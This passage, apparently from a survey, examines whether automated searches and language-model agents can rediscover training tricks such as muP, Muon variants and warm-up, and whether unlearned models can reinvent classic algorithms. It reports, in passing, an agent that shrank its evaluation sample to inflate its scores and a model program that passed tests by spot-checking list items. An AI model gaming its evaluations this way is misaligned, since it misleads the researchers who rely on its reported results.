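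In the other failure, the network's output logits can drift to very large negative values late in training. The team reproduced this in a model with only 2.4 million weights at a learning rate of 0.1. The known fix, z-loss, also worked at this size. It adds a small penalty when the softmax's denominator moves away from 1.

To summarise such results, they trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and defined learning-rate sensitivity as the average gap between the final losses and the lowest one. A run that diverges counts as if its loss had stayed at its starting value. For example, if two runs end at losses of 3.0 and 3.2 and a third diverges from a starting loss of 10.4, the sensitivity is (0 + 0.2 + 7.4)/3, or about 2.5. Longer warm-up lowered the sensitivity, most clearly in the larger models.

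This suggests a better score for a search. A program that tests each candidate only at its best learning rate would find little benefit from QK-layernorm or a long warm-up in a small network. Scoring candidates by learning-rate sensitivity would favor both, but it would require seven training runs per candidate. Someone also has to think of that score, and Wortsman's team knew which failures to look for because large runs had already failed. A system without that history would have to train models of several sizes, notice that the highest safe learning rate falls as they grow, and infer that a high rate in a small network can cause the same failures as a larger size. That inference seems possible for a system that studies its results, but a program that only keeps the highest-scoring candidates would never make it.

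The paper also shows how to predict a failure before it occurs in any large run. The team recorded the largest attention logit in each run and found that every run where it exceeded 10,000 diverged. They fitted a curve to the values from smaller models without QK-layernorm and predicted that the logit would exceed 10,000 in a model with 4.8 billion weights at a learning rate of 0.01. When they trained that model, it diverged as predicted.

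The same method also revealed a problem that nobody had documented well. The typical size of the gradient fell as models grew and was approaching 10⁻⁸, the usual value of ε in AdamW. AdamW divides each step by √v + ε, where √v is a running estimate of the gradient's size. If √v is also 10⁻⁸, ε halves the step, and if √v is ten times smaller, ε shrinks the step to an eleventh. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-weight model at a high learning rate. No score from a small network would have suggested this change. A system could find it by recording many quantities during training and extrapolating each to larger models, but it would then have to work out which trends matter.

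### Learning rates that carry over to wider networks

The best learning rate changes with the size of the network, even when training doesn't fail. In *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate for a simple image network shifted by about a factor of ten as its layers grew from 256 to 8,192 units. Using the small network's rate on the large one gave very poor results.

Adam changes every weight by about the learning rate, η, at each step. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, each of size 1, and all these changes push its output the same way, the output moves by about ηn. With η = 0.001, that is 0.26 for 256 inputs and 8.2 for 8,192. Dividing the learning rate by the width, n, keeps the movement the same as the network gets wider.

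Lowering the learning rate as the network gets wider is right for the hidden layers but wrong for the input weights, because the number of inputs doesn't grow with the width. If the whole network used the same lowered rate, the input weights would hardly learn. The paper's method, maximal update parametrisation (muP), therefore sets the learning rate and the scale of the starting weights separately for each type of layer.

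With muP, people can tune a narrow network and copy its settings to a wide one. The muP paper reports tuning a language model with 40 million weights and copying the settings to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. The large model's validation loss was 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The two runs also differed in how they encoded word positions and in numerical precision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the settings. In a simpler comparison using translation models, with settings copied from a network a quarter as wide, training diverged without muP and worked well with it.

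The proxy network can't be arbitrarily small. For language models, settings generally carried over if the proxy had at least about 256 units per layer, four layers and 5,000 training steps. By that standard, the two- and three-layer proxies in the Lion search were too shallow, and Marfinetz's 500-step runs were too short. Those minimums apply only to settings, and new update rules might need even larger proxies. Dropout and weight decay did not carry over, because the right amount of each depends on both data and model size.

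muP helps a search because a good candidate can fail in a large network just because its learning rate is wrong, as happened to AutoML-Zero's programs that computed the rate from the length of a vector. Choosing a learning rate is tuning, though, so muP doesn't discover any tricks by itself. A search could also discover the width rule if its formulas could use width and each candidate had to train networks of several widths with the same constants. A search with a single proxy network can't reward such a rule, because the width never changes.

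### Why the rates carry over

In *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer*, Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025) later found that muP's theory explains only part of why it works. The theory assumes that changes to the weights line up with the inputs much better than the weights themselves do, and that this difference grows with width. In the language models they measured, this was true only briefly at the start of training. For most of the run, wide and narrow networks need the same relative change per step, meaning the size of the change divided by the size of the weights.

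Weight decay controls that ratio. In AdamW, the updates make the weights grow and weight decay shrinks them by a fraction ηλ at each step. The weights settle at a size where the two effects balance, and the relative change per step is then proportional to √(ηλ).

Suppose a network becomes 16 times as wide, so muP divides the learning rate η by 16. If the weight decay λ stays the same, the relative change falls to a quarter, as muP's theory predicts. If λ rises 16-fold, the relative change ends up the same as in the narrow network, which contradicts the theory. Yet several groups had found that learning rates carry over better when λ is raised this way. The wide network then starts with a quarter of the narrow network's relative change and gradually reaches the full amount. This resembles warm-up, and Kosson's team obtained most of muP's benefit with a stronger warm-up schedule instead.

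People derived muP from mathematics and it worked, but partly for a different reason than the one the derivation gave. This is mildly encouraging for rediscovery, because a search could reach the same practical result without the theory, by holding ηλ fixed and lengthening the warm-up for wider networks. But the trials would have to run long enough for the weights to settle, because the other setting's weakness shows up in longer runs.

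### Optimizer gains that shrink in larger models

A trick that helps a small model may help a larger one less. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The fastest, including Muon, treat each table of weights as a whole instead of adjusting every entry separately. To reach the same loss as these optimizers, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data in the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion weights.

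Seeing this decline takes a lot of compute. If the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of weights, the compute per run grows with the square of that number. Going from 130 million to 1.2 billion weights therefore takes about 85 times as much compute per run. The result at the largest size is also less certain, because the team extrapolated the settings from smaller models instead of tuning them in full.

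Their benchmark also shows that poor tuning can easily distort a ranking of optimizers. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made training of a 100-million-weight model up to twice as fast, a larger gain than any new optimizer achieved over a well-tuned AdamW. Optimizers that look similar can also need quite different settings; the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. A search that gives every candidate the same settings may therefore select the rules that happen to suit those settings.

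Stopping trials early is risky because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate decays, so the leader halfway through a run may lose by the end. AutoML-Zero's hurdles and the early stopping in Li and Talwalkar's random search both saved compute by dropping candidates based on early results.

Small trials also tend to use small batches, which favour different optimizers from large ones. Semenov and colleagues found AdEMAMix and MARS ahead of Muon, but Muon beat MARS in the benchmark by Wen and colleagues, who think batch size is the main reason for the difference. Semenov's most carefully tuned runs used at most 100,000 tokens per batch, while Wen's runs used at least 400,000. AdEMAMix and MARS reduce noise in the gradient, which matters less when the batch is large.

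### Hyperball and the paired Muon benchmark

In June 2026, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, proposed a way to keep the speedup in larger models. Their method, Hyperball, can be added to any optimizer. Let R be the initial size of a table of weights W (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), let u be the direction in which the optimizer wants to move, counted as a step to subtract, and let N scale a table to size 1. The update is

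W ← R · N(W − ηR · N(u))

The table always returns to its initial size, so the learning rate directly sets how far its direction turns at each step. In ordinary training, weight decay controls this turning indirectly, through the balance that Kosson and colleagues describe.

At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 per cent faster than AdamW, while Muon with ordinary weight decay was again only about 10 per cent faster. The follow-up confirms the earlier result for ordinary Muon but suggests much of the decline in speedup came from how people combined Muon with weight decay. A run with 8 billion weights also ended with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although people had chosen the settings of both runs by hand. Learning rates also carried over better with Hyperball. As networks grew from 4 to 512 layers, the best rate varied by a factor of 1.4, compared with about 3 for AdamW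 and 4 for Muon.

A search that used little compute could easily have missed Hyperball. On a public speed benchmark for training a small language model, Muon took 3,325 steps to reach the target loss with or without Hyperball, although Adam improved from 5,625 steps to 4,875 with it. At 1.2 billion weights, runs with Hyperball started slightly worse and overtook the others only as the learning rate decayed, so a search that stopped weak runs early might have eliminated them. But small models did show the advantage once the learning rate had been tuned and the run had finished. With 130 million weights, Muon with Hyperball then had the lower loss at every amount of data from 1 billion to 128 billion tokens.

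Which optimizer wins also depends on what the comparison holds equal. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (October 2026), Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues compared AdamW and Muon on two language models with 18 and 34 million weights, and on two image tasks using models with 2.7 million weights. They tried 23 settings for each optimizer on each task and repeated the selected ones with five random seeds. The table compares the validation loss averaged over the run.

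| What both optimizers get | Language models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| The same data | Muon better by 3.3 to 4.5% | Muon better by 17.0 to 22.4% |
| The same training time | AdamW better by 3.4 to 7.0% | Muon better by 19.7 to 22.3% |

Muon's extra calculations took up more than half of the training time, compared with less than a tenth for AdamW's updates. Akhtar and colleagues cite a much smaller slowdown in a model with 8 billion weights and warn against applying their timings to large models. A search that ranked optimizers by training time on small language models would reject Muon because of a slowdown that largely disappears in large ones. Ranking optimizers only by how much data they need would avoid this error, but it would overlook slowdowns that persist in large models.

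The amount of tuning also mattered. With a single setting drawn at random from the 23, the expected loss was 7.5 per cent above the best in the set for AdamW and 13.7 per cent for Muon. With five settings, the gaps fell to 0.4 and 1.7 per cent. Testing each candidate with five settings would make a search much fairer to rules like Muon, but it would take five times as much compute.

### Gains that grow in larger models

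Some methods become more valuable as models grow, and these may account for most of the progress in language models. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They tried to find out which methods were responsible.

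They first removed individual improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements to activation functions, position encodings, normalisation, learning-rate schedules and optimizers each reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. The effects also overlapped. All the improvements together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older type of language model, while multiplying the individual savings would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

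When the team changed four of these components back to older versions and trained models of different sizes, the loss fell with added compute at almost the same rate as with the newer versions. The gap between Adam and plain gradient descent also looked constant. These results suggest that many ordinary training tricks give a similar percentage benefit in small and large models, which would help a search. They are somewhat at odds with the shrinking advantage of Muon, but Gundlach's team tested different optimizers and much smaller models.

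By contrast, the move from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed by a larger factor at larger scales. The factor was about 8 at a loss that small models can reach, about 29 at a lower loss, and 352 when extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023.

The other method whose benefit grew was a better division of compute between model size and data. An influential rule from 2020, named after Jared Kaplan, put most additional compute into larger models. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increased model size and data in equal proportion, which Gundlach and colleagues calculate was 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 compute budgets. Later studies traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the test models and to a warm-up that stayed the same length in every run. Experts with all the existing know-how drew the wrong conclusion from small experiments, so an automated search could make the same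 mistake.

These savings, multiplied by a factor of 2.6 for everything else, give a total saving of about 3,360-fold. The two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88 per cent of the logarithm of that total.

That share is uncertain. The Transformers in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, so the factor of 352 comes from extending fitted lines to budgets many thousands of times larger. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to published results, found hardly any sign that new methods had changed how quickly performance improves with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts Gundlach's finding but suggests another reason for it, that people may have developed methods that help at large scale because they were scaling up. If so, a search confined to small models might find different methods that suit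 small models better, and nothing in its results would show that they were the wrong ones for a large model.

Gundlach's team points out that a training method could even make small models worse and large models better. A search could look for such methods by testing each candidate at two sizes and ranking it by how much its loss falls from the smaller to the larger. Suppose candidate A has a loss of 4.0 in the small model and 3.6 in the larger one, while B has 4.1 and 3.4. A search that uses only the small model keeps A, but B improves more with size and is better in the larger model. Ranking by improvement requires less noisy measurements than ranking by loss at one size, because errors in both measurements affect the difference. It also requires a compute-intensive larger run even for candidates that do badly in the small model.

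### What the searches cost

The searches described so far used vastly different amounts of computation. The table lists the reported figures and the equivalent number of days on a single processor core or accelerator chip.

| Search | Reported cost | Converted |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero, one broad search | 10,000 processes for 5 days | 50,000 core-days (1.2 million core-hours) |
| Ten optimizers that trained one another | 500,000 cores for 10 days | 5 million core-days (120 million core-hours) |
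| Zoph and Le's architecture search | 800 GPUs for 14 or 28 days | 11,200 or 22,400 GPU-days |
| Evolution of cells, one search | 450 GPUs for about 7 days | about 3,150 GPU-days |
| Lion, all searches | about 3,000 TPU v2 days | about 3,000 TPU-days |
| VeLO | about 4,000 TPU-months | about 120,000 TPU-days |
| Celo2, one meta-training run, without the manual search for its recipe | 4.5 GPU-hours | 0.2 GPU-days |

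The AutoML-Zero figure assumes one process per core. Core-days and chip-days aren't comparable, because a chip built for machine learning does far more arithmetic in a day than a single core. Even two GPUs from different years can differ several-fold in speed, so the table is only good for rough comparisons.

The time each trial took explains much of what each search could find. AutoML-Zero's trillion programs averaged about 4 milliseconds each on one core, so the search could begin with empty programs and discard nearly everything it tried. A trial in the Lion search could take roughly 300,000 times as long, which made starting from empty programs far less practical.

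The ten optimizers that trained one another took about 100 times as many core-hours as one broad AutoML-Zero search. Fewer might have been enough, since Metz and colleagues say that their set of training tasks was probably larger than necessary and that they didn't try other sets because of the computation required.

### 25,000 trials with longer runs

Lion's costs make a useful example because *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* gives both the number and the length of the trials. One search used 100 TPU v2 chips for about 72 hours. Take 25,000 trials, about as many as it ran, at 20 minutes each, and suppose each trial then needs 10 or 1,000 times as much compute:

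| Compute per trial | Time per trial on one chip | 25,000 trials | Time on 100 chips | Trials for the original budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the Lion search | 20 minutes | 347 chip-days | 3.5 days | 25,000 |
| 10 times as much | 3.3 hours | 3,470 chip-days | 35 days | 2,500 |
| 1,000 times as much | 14 days | 347,000 chip-days | 9.5 years | 25 |

Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of weights grows with the square root of the compute, so 10 times the compute trains a model about 3 times as large. With 1,000 times the compute, a proxy with a million weights would grow to about 32 million, a quarter of the size of the smallest model in the 2025 optimizer benchmark.

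More chips would shorten the search only up to a point, because evolution builds later candidates from earlier results and so can't run all 25,000 trials at once. If the search needed 100 rounds of 250 trials, the longest version would take almost four years even with a separate chip for every trial.

Laboratories seldom publish how much computation their experiments use, so the nearest comparison is the computation used in their training runs. Google gives the peak speed of a TPU v2 chip as 45 trillion operations per second. At that speed, the 3,000 TPU-days used to find Lion come to about 1.2 × 10²² operations, though real programs run well below the peak. Gundlach's team uses a figure of 1.3 × 10²² operations for training a notable language model of 2023. Finding Lion took at most about as much computation as training one such model.

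The final tests used more compute than the search. The largest ran on 512 TPU v4 chips, each with about six times the peak speed of a TPU v2. One day of such a test is therefore equivalent to about 3,100 TPU v2 days, slightly more than all the searches for Lion combined.

If the hardware ran at peak speed, 25,000 trials, each with 1,000 times the compute, would need about 1.35 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly as many as 100 training runs of a notable 2023 model. According to an estimate that Gundlach's team cites, compute budgets for such models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued for three more years, this search would use about one and a half times as much compute as training a notable model in 2026. A large laboratory could afford the search, but few other organizations could.

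A staged search uses much less compute. A program could run all 25,000 candidates at the original size, the best 250 with 10 times the compute, the best 25 with 100 times and the best two or three with 1,000 times. Each of the three later stages would add about 10 per cent to the compute used in the first, or about 30 per cent in all. The search that found Lion selected programs in a similar way. But this procedure tests a candidate in a larger model only if it ranks in the top 1 per cent at the smallest size. It would work for tricks like squared ReLU, but would probably discard QK-layernorm unless the first stage also included learning rates high enough to make small models fail.

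## Searches run by language models, and tests with knowledge removed

Another way to save compute is to propose better candidates. Random mutation is wasteful, as the many duplicate programs in the Lion search showed. A language model can write changes that make sense both as code and as machine learning, so researchers now often use one instead. But it can do this because it learned from text that contains the human know-how a rediscovery would have to exclude.

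### A language model in place of random mutation

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) describes the general procedure. A program called a harness runs an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the new candidates, rather than random changes to the parents producing them. The harness gives the model a prompt containing the parents and the goal.

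A language model can make improvements that ordinary evolution struggles to reach because they require several changes at once. Suppose the best optimizer so far is plain gradient descent, w ← w − ηg. Adding momentum takes one line that updates a velocity v and another that uses v to change the weights. The first line has no effect without the second, and the second stops training if v is still zero, so random mutation gets no reward for adding only one of them. A language model can write both lines in one proposal, but mostly because it has already seen momentum in its training data.

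The best-known systems of this kind are FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve. According to *The Agentic Researcher* (Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026), AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions across a broad collection of mathematical problems and improved on several of them. The improvements are good evidence of discovery, because its language model can't have copied a whole solution that nobody had written down. The model may have seen the known solutions in its training text, so matching them is much weaker evidence.

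This asymmetry makes language models poorly suited to testing whether search can rediscover training methods. A model's training data almost certainly describes any well-known training trick, probably many times. The model can draw on those descriptions even when the search space and starting program are as bare as in AutoML-Zero.

### How much depends on the first proposals

Sakarvadia's team measured how much these searches gain from building on earlier results. They built 12 simple harnesses by combining four ways of prompting for a change with three ways of picking parents. They compared these with a model that received the same starting candidate each time and never saw its earlier results. Both approaches got the same number of tokens. The five tasks included packing 26 circles into a square, finding a short route through 100 cities and scheduling computing jobs.

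On every task, several harnesses did better than repeated independent attempts, but others did worse, and the best harness varied by task and model. On the circle task, independent attempts beat most of the harnesses. In independent attempts, the model can draw only on the prompt and its training, so where these attempts did better, the harnesses' feedback added little or even did harm.

One reason is that the candidates become more alike as a search goes on, which Sakarvadia and colleagues call mode collapse. Forcing more variety didn't reliably help. Three more elaborate harnesses from other groups produced far more varied routes through the 100 cities, but their average score was slightly worse. The quality of the early candidates predicted the final result better than variety did, so the team spent part of the budget on independent attempts and started the search from the best of them.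 This improved the three harnesses by 2 to 21 per cent.

None of the five tasks involved training a network, so the numbers may not carry over to optimizers or architectures. If the pattern does carry over, the model's first ideas would account for much of a good result, and a search would have a warm start even when its initial program is empty.

### An agent that improved Muon

Zimmer and colleagues gave a language model more freedom than a harness does. Their agent could read and edit code, run experiments, search the literature and keep a written report. In one case study, they gave it the code from the optimizer benchmark by Semenov's group and an open question, whether Muon, which stores one running average per weight, could do better with two, as AdamW has.

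The agent worked for more than twenty hours without human intervention and documented over 40 experiments on a language model with 124 million weights. It found two improvements. Normalising the momentum before Muon's evening-out step lowered perplexity by about 3 per cent, and adding weight decay lowered it by about 2 per cent. Together they lowered it by about 5 per cent, as expected from two independent effects (0.97 × 0.98 is about 0.95). A version without the second running average lowered it by about 4.8 per cent, so the extra memory in the original question was nearly useless.

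This is good engineering, but it counts for very little as rediscovery, because weight decay is a standard part of AdamW and this code happened to implement Muon without it. The agent also found three papers that normalise Muon's updates in different ways (NorMuon, AdaMuon and Muon+), and it implemented two of them for comparison. Zimmer's team say they can't guarantee that the agent's combination is new, and they present it as a starting point because they tested only one architecture and one dataset.

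People also supplied know-how about running experiments. The agent worked under ten written rules, each a response to a failure the team had seen. One rule is to change exactly one thing per experiment. Another is to use small runs only to catch bugs, never to draw conclusions, a rule that the Lion team's meta-overfitting curves also support. Before the rules, an agent had reduced the number of evaluation samples "to speed up evaluation", which improved its scores. So even a model that had read the literature on research methods did not reliably follow those methods until somebody spelled them out.

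### OPTScientist

*OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) restricts the language model to writing optimizers in a small programming language. The system uses prompts to define four roles: one proposes a hypothesis, one writes candidate programs, one compiles and tests them, and one reviews the results. Candidates train language models of increasing size, from 50 million to 514 million weights. If the search keeps failing in the same way, the system can add a small operation to the programming language.

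The language can already express momentum, Adam's scaling, the sign update, weight decay, clipping and Muon's evening-out step, called "polar" in the language. In the paper's examples, momentum takes one line and simplified Muon takes two.

The search's best optimizer, RS-MR, applies to tables of weights, while AdamW trains everything else. Its core is

u = polar(row_norm(m))

where m is the momentum and row_norm scales every row of it to a common size. RS-MR then damps the step slightly and multiplies each block of the table by two gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on how well directions agree. One of them compares the proposed step with the current gradient. If their cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, −1 for opposite ones) is 0.3, the gate is 0.88, and if it is −0.3, the gate is 0.12. Moving further when directions agree is also the idea behind Rprop and AddSign.

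The search had little left to discover, because the polar step, the row normalisation and the comparison of blocks are all single operations in the language. An example program in the appendix consists of momentum followed by polar(row_norm(m)), though Li and colleagues may have written that example after the search. They acknowledge that the search depends on its seed programs and on the prior knowledge in its prompts. According to the appendix, the ten best programs, including RS-MR, were discovered with OpenEvolve, a general-purpose harness, so it isn't clear how much the four roles contributed.

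On a language model with 1.1 billion weights, RS-MR reached 0.7984 bits per byte (a measure of how well the model predicts text; lower is better). Muon reached 0.8029 and AdamW 0.8984. The gain over Muon is 0.57 per cent, and the gap between Muon and AdamW is about 21 times as large. AdamW had only a small deficit at a similar size in the well-tuned benchmark by Wen's group, so it was probably poorly tuned here. If so, RS-MR's small lead over Muon may also depend on settings.

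Both this search and Zimmer's agent ended up normalising the momentum before the polar step. The two results are not independent evidence that the idea is good, because it was in the literature by 2026 and both models had been exposed to the same papers.

### An architecture agent and its "independent rediscoveries"

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) makes the most explicit claim of rediscovery. Over about ten weeks and 2,400 GPU-hours, a single agent ran roughly a hundred experiments on an unusual vision transformer. The model used attention only between channels, the features that the network computes, instead of between regions of the image as an ordinary vision transformer does, so standard recipes didn't fit it exactly. The agent kept a change if accuracy rose and reverted it otherwise. It had no access to the literature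 during the first 42 experiments.

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 69.7 to 96.6 per cent. Four fifths of that gain came from the first experiment, which added a feedforward layer to each attention block, as in every standard transformer. This was logged as a configuration change, so the layer was already in the code that people had supplied, and the agent only had to switch it on. The agent set the layer's relative width in most stages to 4, the usual value in transformers.

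Safdar and Saadeldin list six well-known findings that the agent "independently" reached. Their log makes it possible to check what each rests on:

| Claimed rediscovery | Evidence in the log | What the agent already had |
|---|---|---|
| One attention head beats several | Accuracy fell by 1.13 and 0.36 points with more heads | The starting design had one head |
| A 5-by-5 kernel is best | 5-by-5 gained 0.16 points, 7-by-7 lost 0.26 | Access to the literature |
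| Deeper beats wider | Four experiments | Access to the literature in two of them |
| Switching off layers at random hurts a network that underfits | Removing it gained 0.46 points | An existing setting |
| RMSNorm and layer normalisation are not equivalent | RMSNorm lost 0.23 points | Access to the literature |
| Feedforward layers are essential | Removing them cost 1.07 points | An existing setting |

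None of the six findings required the agent to invent a component. Three came from testing settings that people had built in, and the evidence for some of the others is thin. The paper describes the second finding as being about the query and key kernels, but the experiments it cites changed the kernel for encoding position. When the agent did enlarge the query and key kernels in most stages, accuracy fell by 0.72 points. Two of the four experiments on depth moved layers from one stage to another, which doesn't compare depth with width. Several differences are also small enough to be due to chance. Yang's group found that changing only the random seed could change CIFAR-10 accuracy by up to 0.39 points, though in other networks, and this agent ran most designs only once.

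The larger problem is what the model had learned in training, before the project began. Safdar and Saadeldin call a finding independent if the agent had not looked up the relevant paper during the project. Yet experiment 30, run without literature access, is titled "Layer Scale (CaiT-style)", after a published vision transformer. Experiment 42 tested normalising queries and keys, which engineers had already used to stabilise large models. Cutting off the literature search did not remove what the model had already learned from published work. The paper describes the agent as selecting and adapting ideas from published work, and it leaves open whether the rediscoveries are only patterns from the training data.

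One comparison within the project hints at how much the literature matters. Before the agent had access to it, 2 of 42 experiments changed the code substantively, and the last 29 brought only small gains. Afterwards, 16 of 21 changed the code, and accuracy started to rise again. But the agent was also given explicit permission to change the code at the same moment, so it is impossible to tell which made the difference.

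The agent also made the same mistake as the simpler searches. It found that CIFAR-10 accuracy improved without mixup (training on blends of two pictures) and without label smoothing (training the network to give slightly less certain answers), so it also left both out when it moved to a larger network and a harder dataset, where they would have helped. It did not retest them until a person told it to revisit the training recipe.

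### How to make a model forget an algorithm

A language model may reproduce a method from its training data instead of reinventing it. The direct way to rule this out is to train a new model on text without the method, but that costs as much as training any other model. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, instead used unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it no longer shows some piece of knowledge. They chose 20 classic computer science algorithms, such as Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor and Dijkstra's method for shortest paths, and made a separate copy of each model for each algorithm.

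The first stage taught the model to answer that it didn't know the algorithm. To get realistic examples, the team replaced the algorithm's name in questions with a random string. The original model had never seen the string, so it said it didn't know it. The team then put the real name back and trained the model on about 3,000 of these question-and-answer pairs.

The second stage used reinforcement learning. For each of 40 to 60 questions, the model wrote 16 answers, and another language model judged them. An answer earned 1 if it was readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm, and 0 otherwise. Training made an answer more or less likely according to

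(reward − average reward of the group) / spread of the group

If 4 of the 16 answers earn a point, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so those four answers get a value of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all 16 fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from them, which is why the first stage was necessary.

Two further measures made the forgetting more thorough. The judge gave a score of zero to answers that described the central idea without naming it, and the team began each answer with the words "Okay, I remember it:" so that the model couldn't pass just by opening with a refusal. To preserve the model's other abilities, the team trained it at the same time on about 20,000 ordinary mathematics and programming questions, with the original model's answers as targets.

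### What the models recovered

The altered models then had to solve a programming problem that required the missing algorithm. For Dijkstra's algorithm, the task was to find a new way to compute shortest paths in a network with N points, with a running time that grows no faster than N². The model had up to 20 rounds to run code and submit solutions. After a failure, a second copy of the same altered model commented on what went wrong. A submission had to give correct answers and run about as fast as a reference program, and people checked every accepted program by hand.

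There were three levels of help: none beyond the task itself, a general hint about the approach, and an explanation of every step in plain language. At each level, a model had 128 trials per algorithm. The table gives the share of the 20 algorithms that a model solved at least once:

| Model | Before unlearning, no hint | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 95% | 50% | 65% | 100% |
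| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85% | 30% | 45% | 80% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 100% | 55% | 70% | 100% |

The Qwen models have 4 billion weights and Gemma has 12 billion. The two models that reason at length before answering did much better than the one that doesn't. Without hints, all three models failed on nine of the 20 algorithms in every trial.

Difficulty explains much of the pattern. Zhao and colleagues used difficulty ratings from a programming-contest website, which cover 18 of the algorithms. At least one model recovered 11 of the 12 easier ones, and no model recovered any of the six harder ones.

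The exception among the easier ones is the Boyer–Moore majority vote, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. It goes through the list with one candidate and one counter, adds 1 when an item matches the candidate, subtracts 1 when it doesn't, and takes the next item as the new candidate whenever the counter is at zero. The reference program has seven lines. Gemma and the better Qwen model solved the task in over 95 per cent of trials before unlearning and in none afterwards. One Gemma program passed the automatic tests by checking items at pseudorandom positions, but it didn't count because it would fail on a worst-case list.

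Many training tricks, such as momentum and gradient clipping, are just as short, at a line or two of code. Their length is weak evidence of how easily someone who had never seen them would think of them.

### Knowledge left behind and abilities lost

Zhao's team treat the recovery rates as a rough upper bound on what these models could invent, because any knowledge left after unlearning only helps them. There is good evidence that some knowledge remained. On test questions, an average of 90 to 96 per cent of answers revealed nothing about the target algorithm, but for Dijkstra's algorithm the figure was only 72 to 82 per cent. Gemma then recovered Dijkstra's algorithm in 88 per cent of trials, compared with 52 per cent before unlearning, a result better described as recall than as invention.

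The procedure also removed only one algorithm at a time. Prim's algorithm, which finds the shortest set of links that connects a group of points, is almost the same as Dijkstra's, except that it picks the next point by the length of a single link instead of the total distance from the start. A model that has lost one of them can work from the other, but this doesn't always help. When Prim's algorithm was the target, only Gemma succeeded, in 3 per cent of trials. Training tricks are at least as closely related as these two algorithms. Removing momentum from a model that still knows Adam would remove very little, so a fair test would have to remove all the related methods together.

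Other features of the experiment make the models look less inventive than they may be. Unlearning damaged the models, and Gemma's average score on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 82 to 68 per cent. The copy that had lost the inverse Burrows–Wheeler transform (a step in decompressing text) scored 46 per cent, and the one that had lost the Hungarian algorithm for assigning tasks scored 53. Both algorithms are among the nine that no model recovered. The altered models could still program when given step-by-step hints, but following instructions is easier than inventing a method. A few failures were not caused by forgetting. For example, even before unlearning, the better Qwen model never solved the task for Strassen's method of multiplying matrices without a hint.

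The three models were also small, and each had at most 2,560 rounds per algorithm at each level of help, about a tenth of the number of programs that one Lion search trained. "Bound" is therefore too strong a word for the result, which measures only how these somewhat damaged models performed within that limit, with some of the knowledge that was meant to be removed still in place.

More trials might have changed the outcome, but more rounds probably would not have changed it much. When the team removed the comments on failed programs, the better Qwen model's average success rate fell from 30 to 21 per cent, and with comments from a much stronger model it rose to 37. The model solved 50 per cent of the algorithms in all three cases. Rounds after the first two to five added no new algorithms. Zhao's team suggest that success depends on the direction a model takes at the beginning of a trial,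 and that later rounds mostly refine it. This agrees with what Sakarvadia's team found on quite different tasks.

### Blocking the name alone

In a milder experiment, the team left the weights unchanged and only stopped the models from writing the names of algorithms. At every step of an answer, the program blocked the word pieces that begin such names. This test included two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion weights.

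Average success fell by 23 percentage points across the four models. For Pollard's rho, a method for factoring numbers, the success rate fell from 75 and 88 per cent to zero in the two smaller models, but was still 38 and 63 per cent in the two larger ones. All four models still contained the algorithm and had lost only the word that usually leads to it.

Blocking the pieces also did some harm to general performance. For Dijkstra's algorithm, one list included single letters such as d and f, which programs also use as variable names, and scores on general programming and mathematics tests dropped by 4 and 6 points. But the fall in success was much larger. A language model that solves a problem easily may be poor at working out the solution without its name. When an agent proposes warm-up or weight decay by name, that is no evidence that it could have found the technique without already knowing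 it.

### From algorithms to training tricks

Training tricks differ from these algorithms in some ways that would make the tricks harder to reinvent. The shortest-path task specifies a target running time, which reveals that a fast enough method exists. A search for training tricks would get no such hint that starting with a low learning rate could make training more stable. A test can also show within seconds whether a shortest-path program is correct, while a trick may improve the loss by a few per cent after hours of training and may do so only in large networks.

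In another respect, training tricks are easier to rediscover, because partial success improves the score. Even a crude form of learning-rate decay lowers the loss, whereas half an algorithm fails every test. AutoML-Zero improved a flawed version of gradient descent in this way. Zhao's models couldn't, because their only feedback was whether a submission had passed and a copy of the model's analysis of the failure. A test closer to the question would remove the related training methods together, let the model run thousands of training experiments, and score it on the resulting loss.

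### Models that have read only old text

A model trained only on text from before a method existed needs no unlearning, so it contains no remnants of the method and no unlearning procedure has damaged it. The language model talkie, for example, was trained only on text written before 1931, which predates electronic computers and nearly all of the practice of training neural networks. That text could still have included calculus, and even Cauchy's method of gradient descent.

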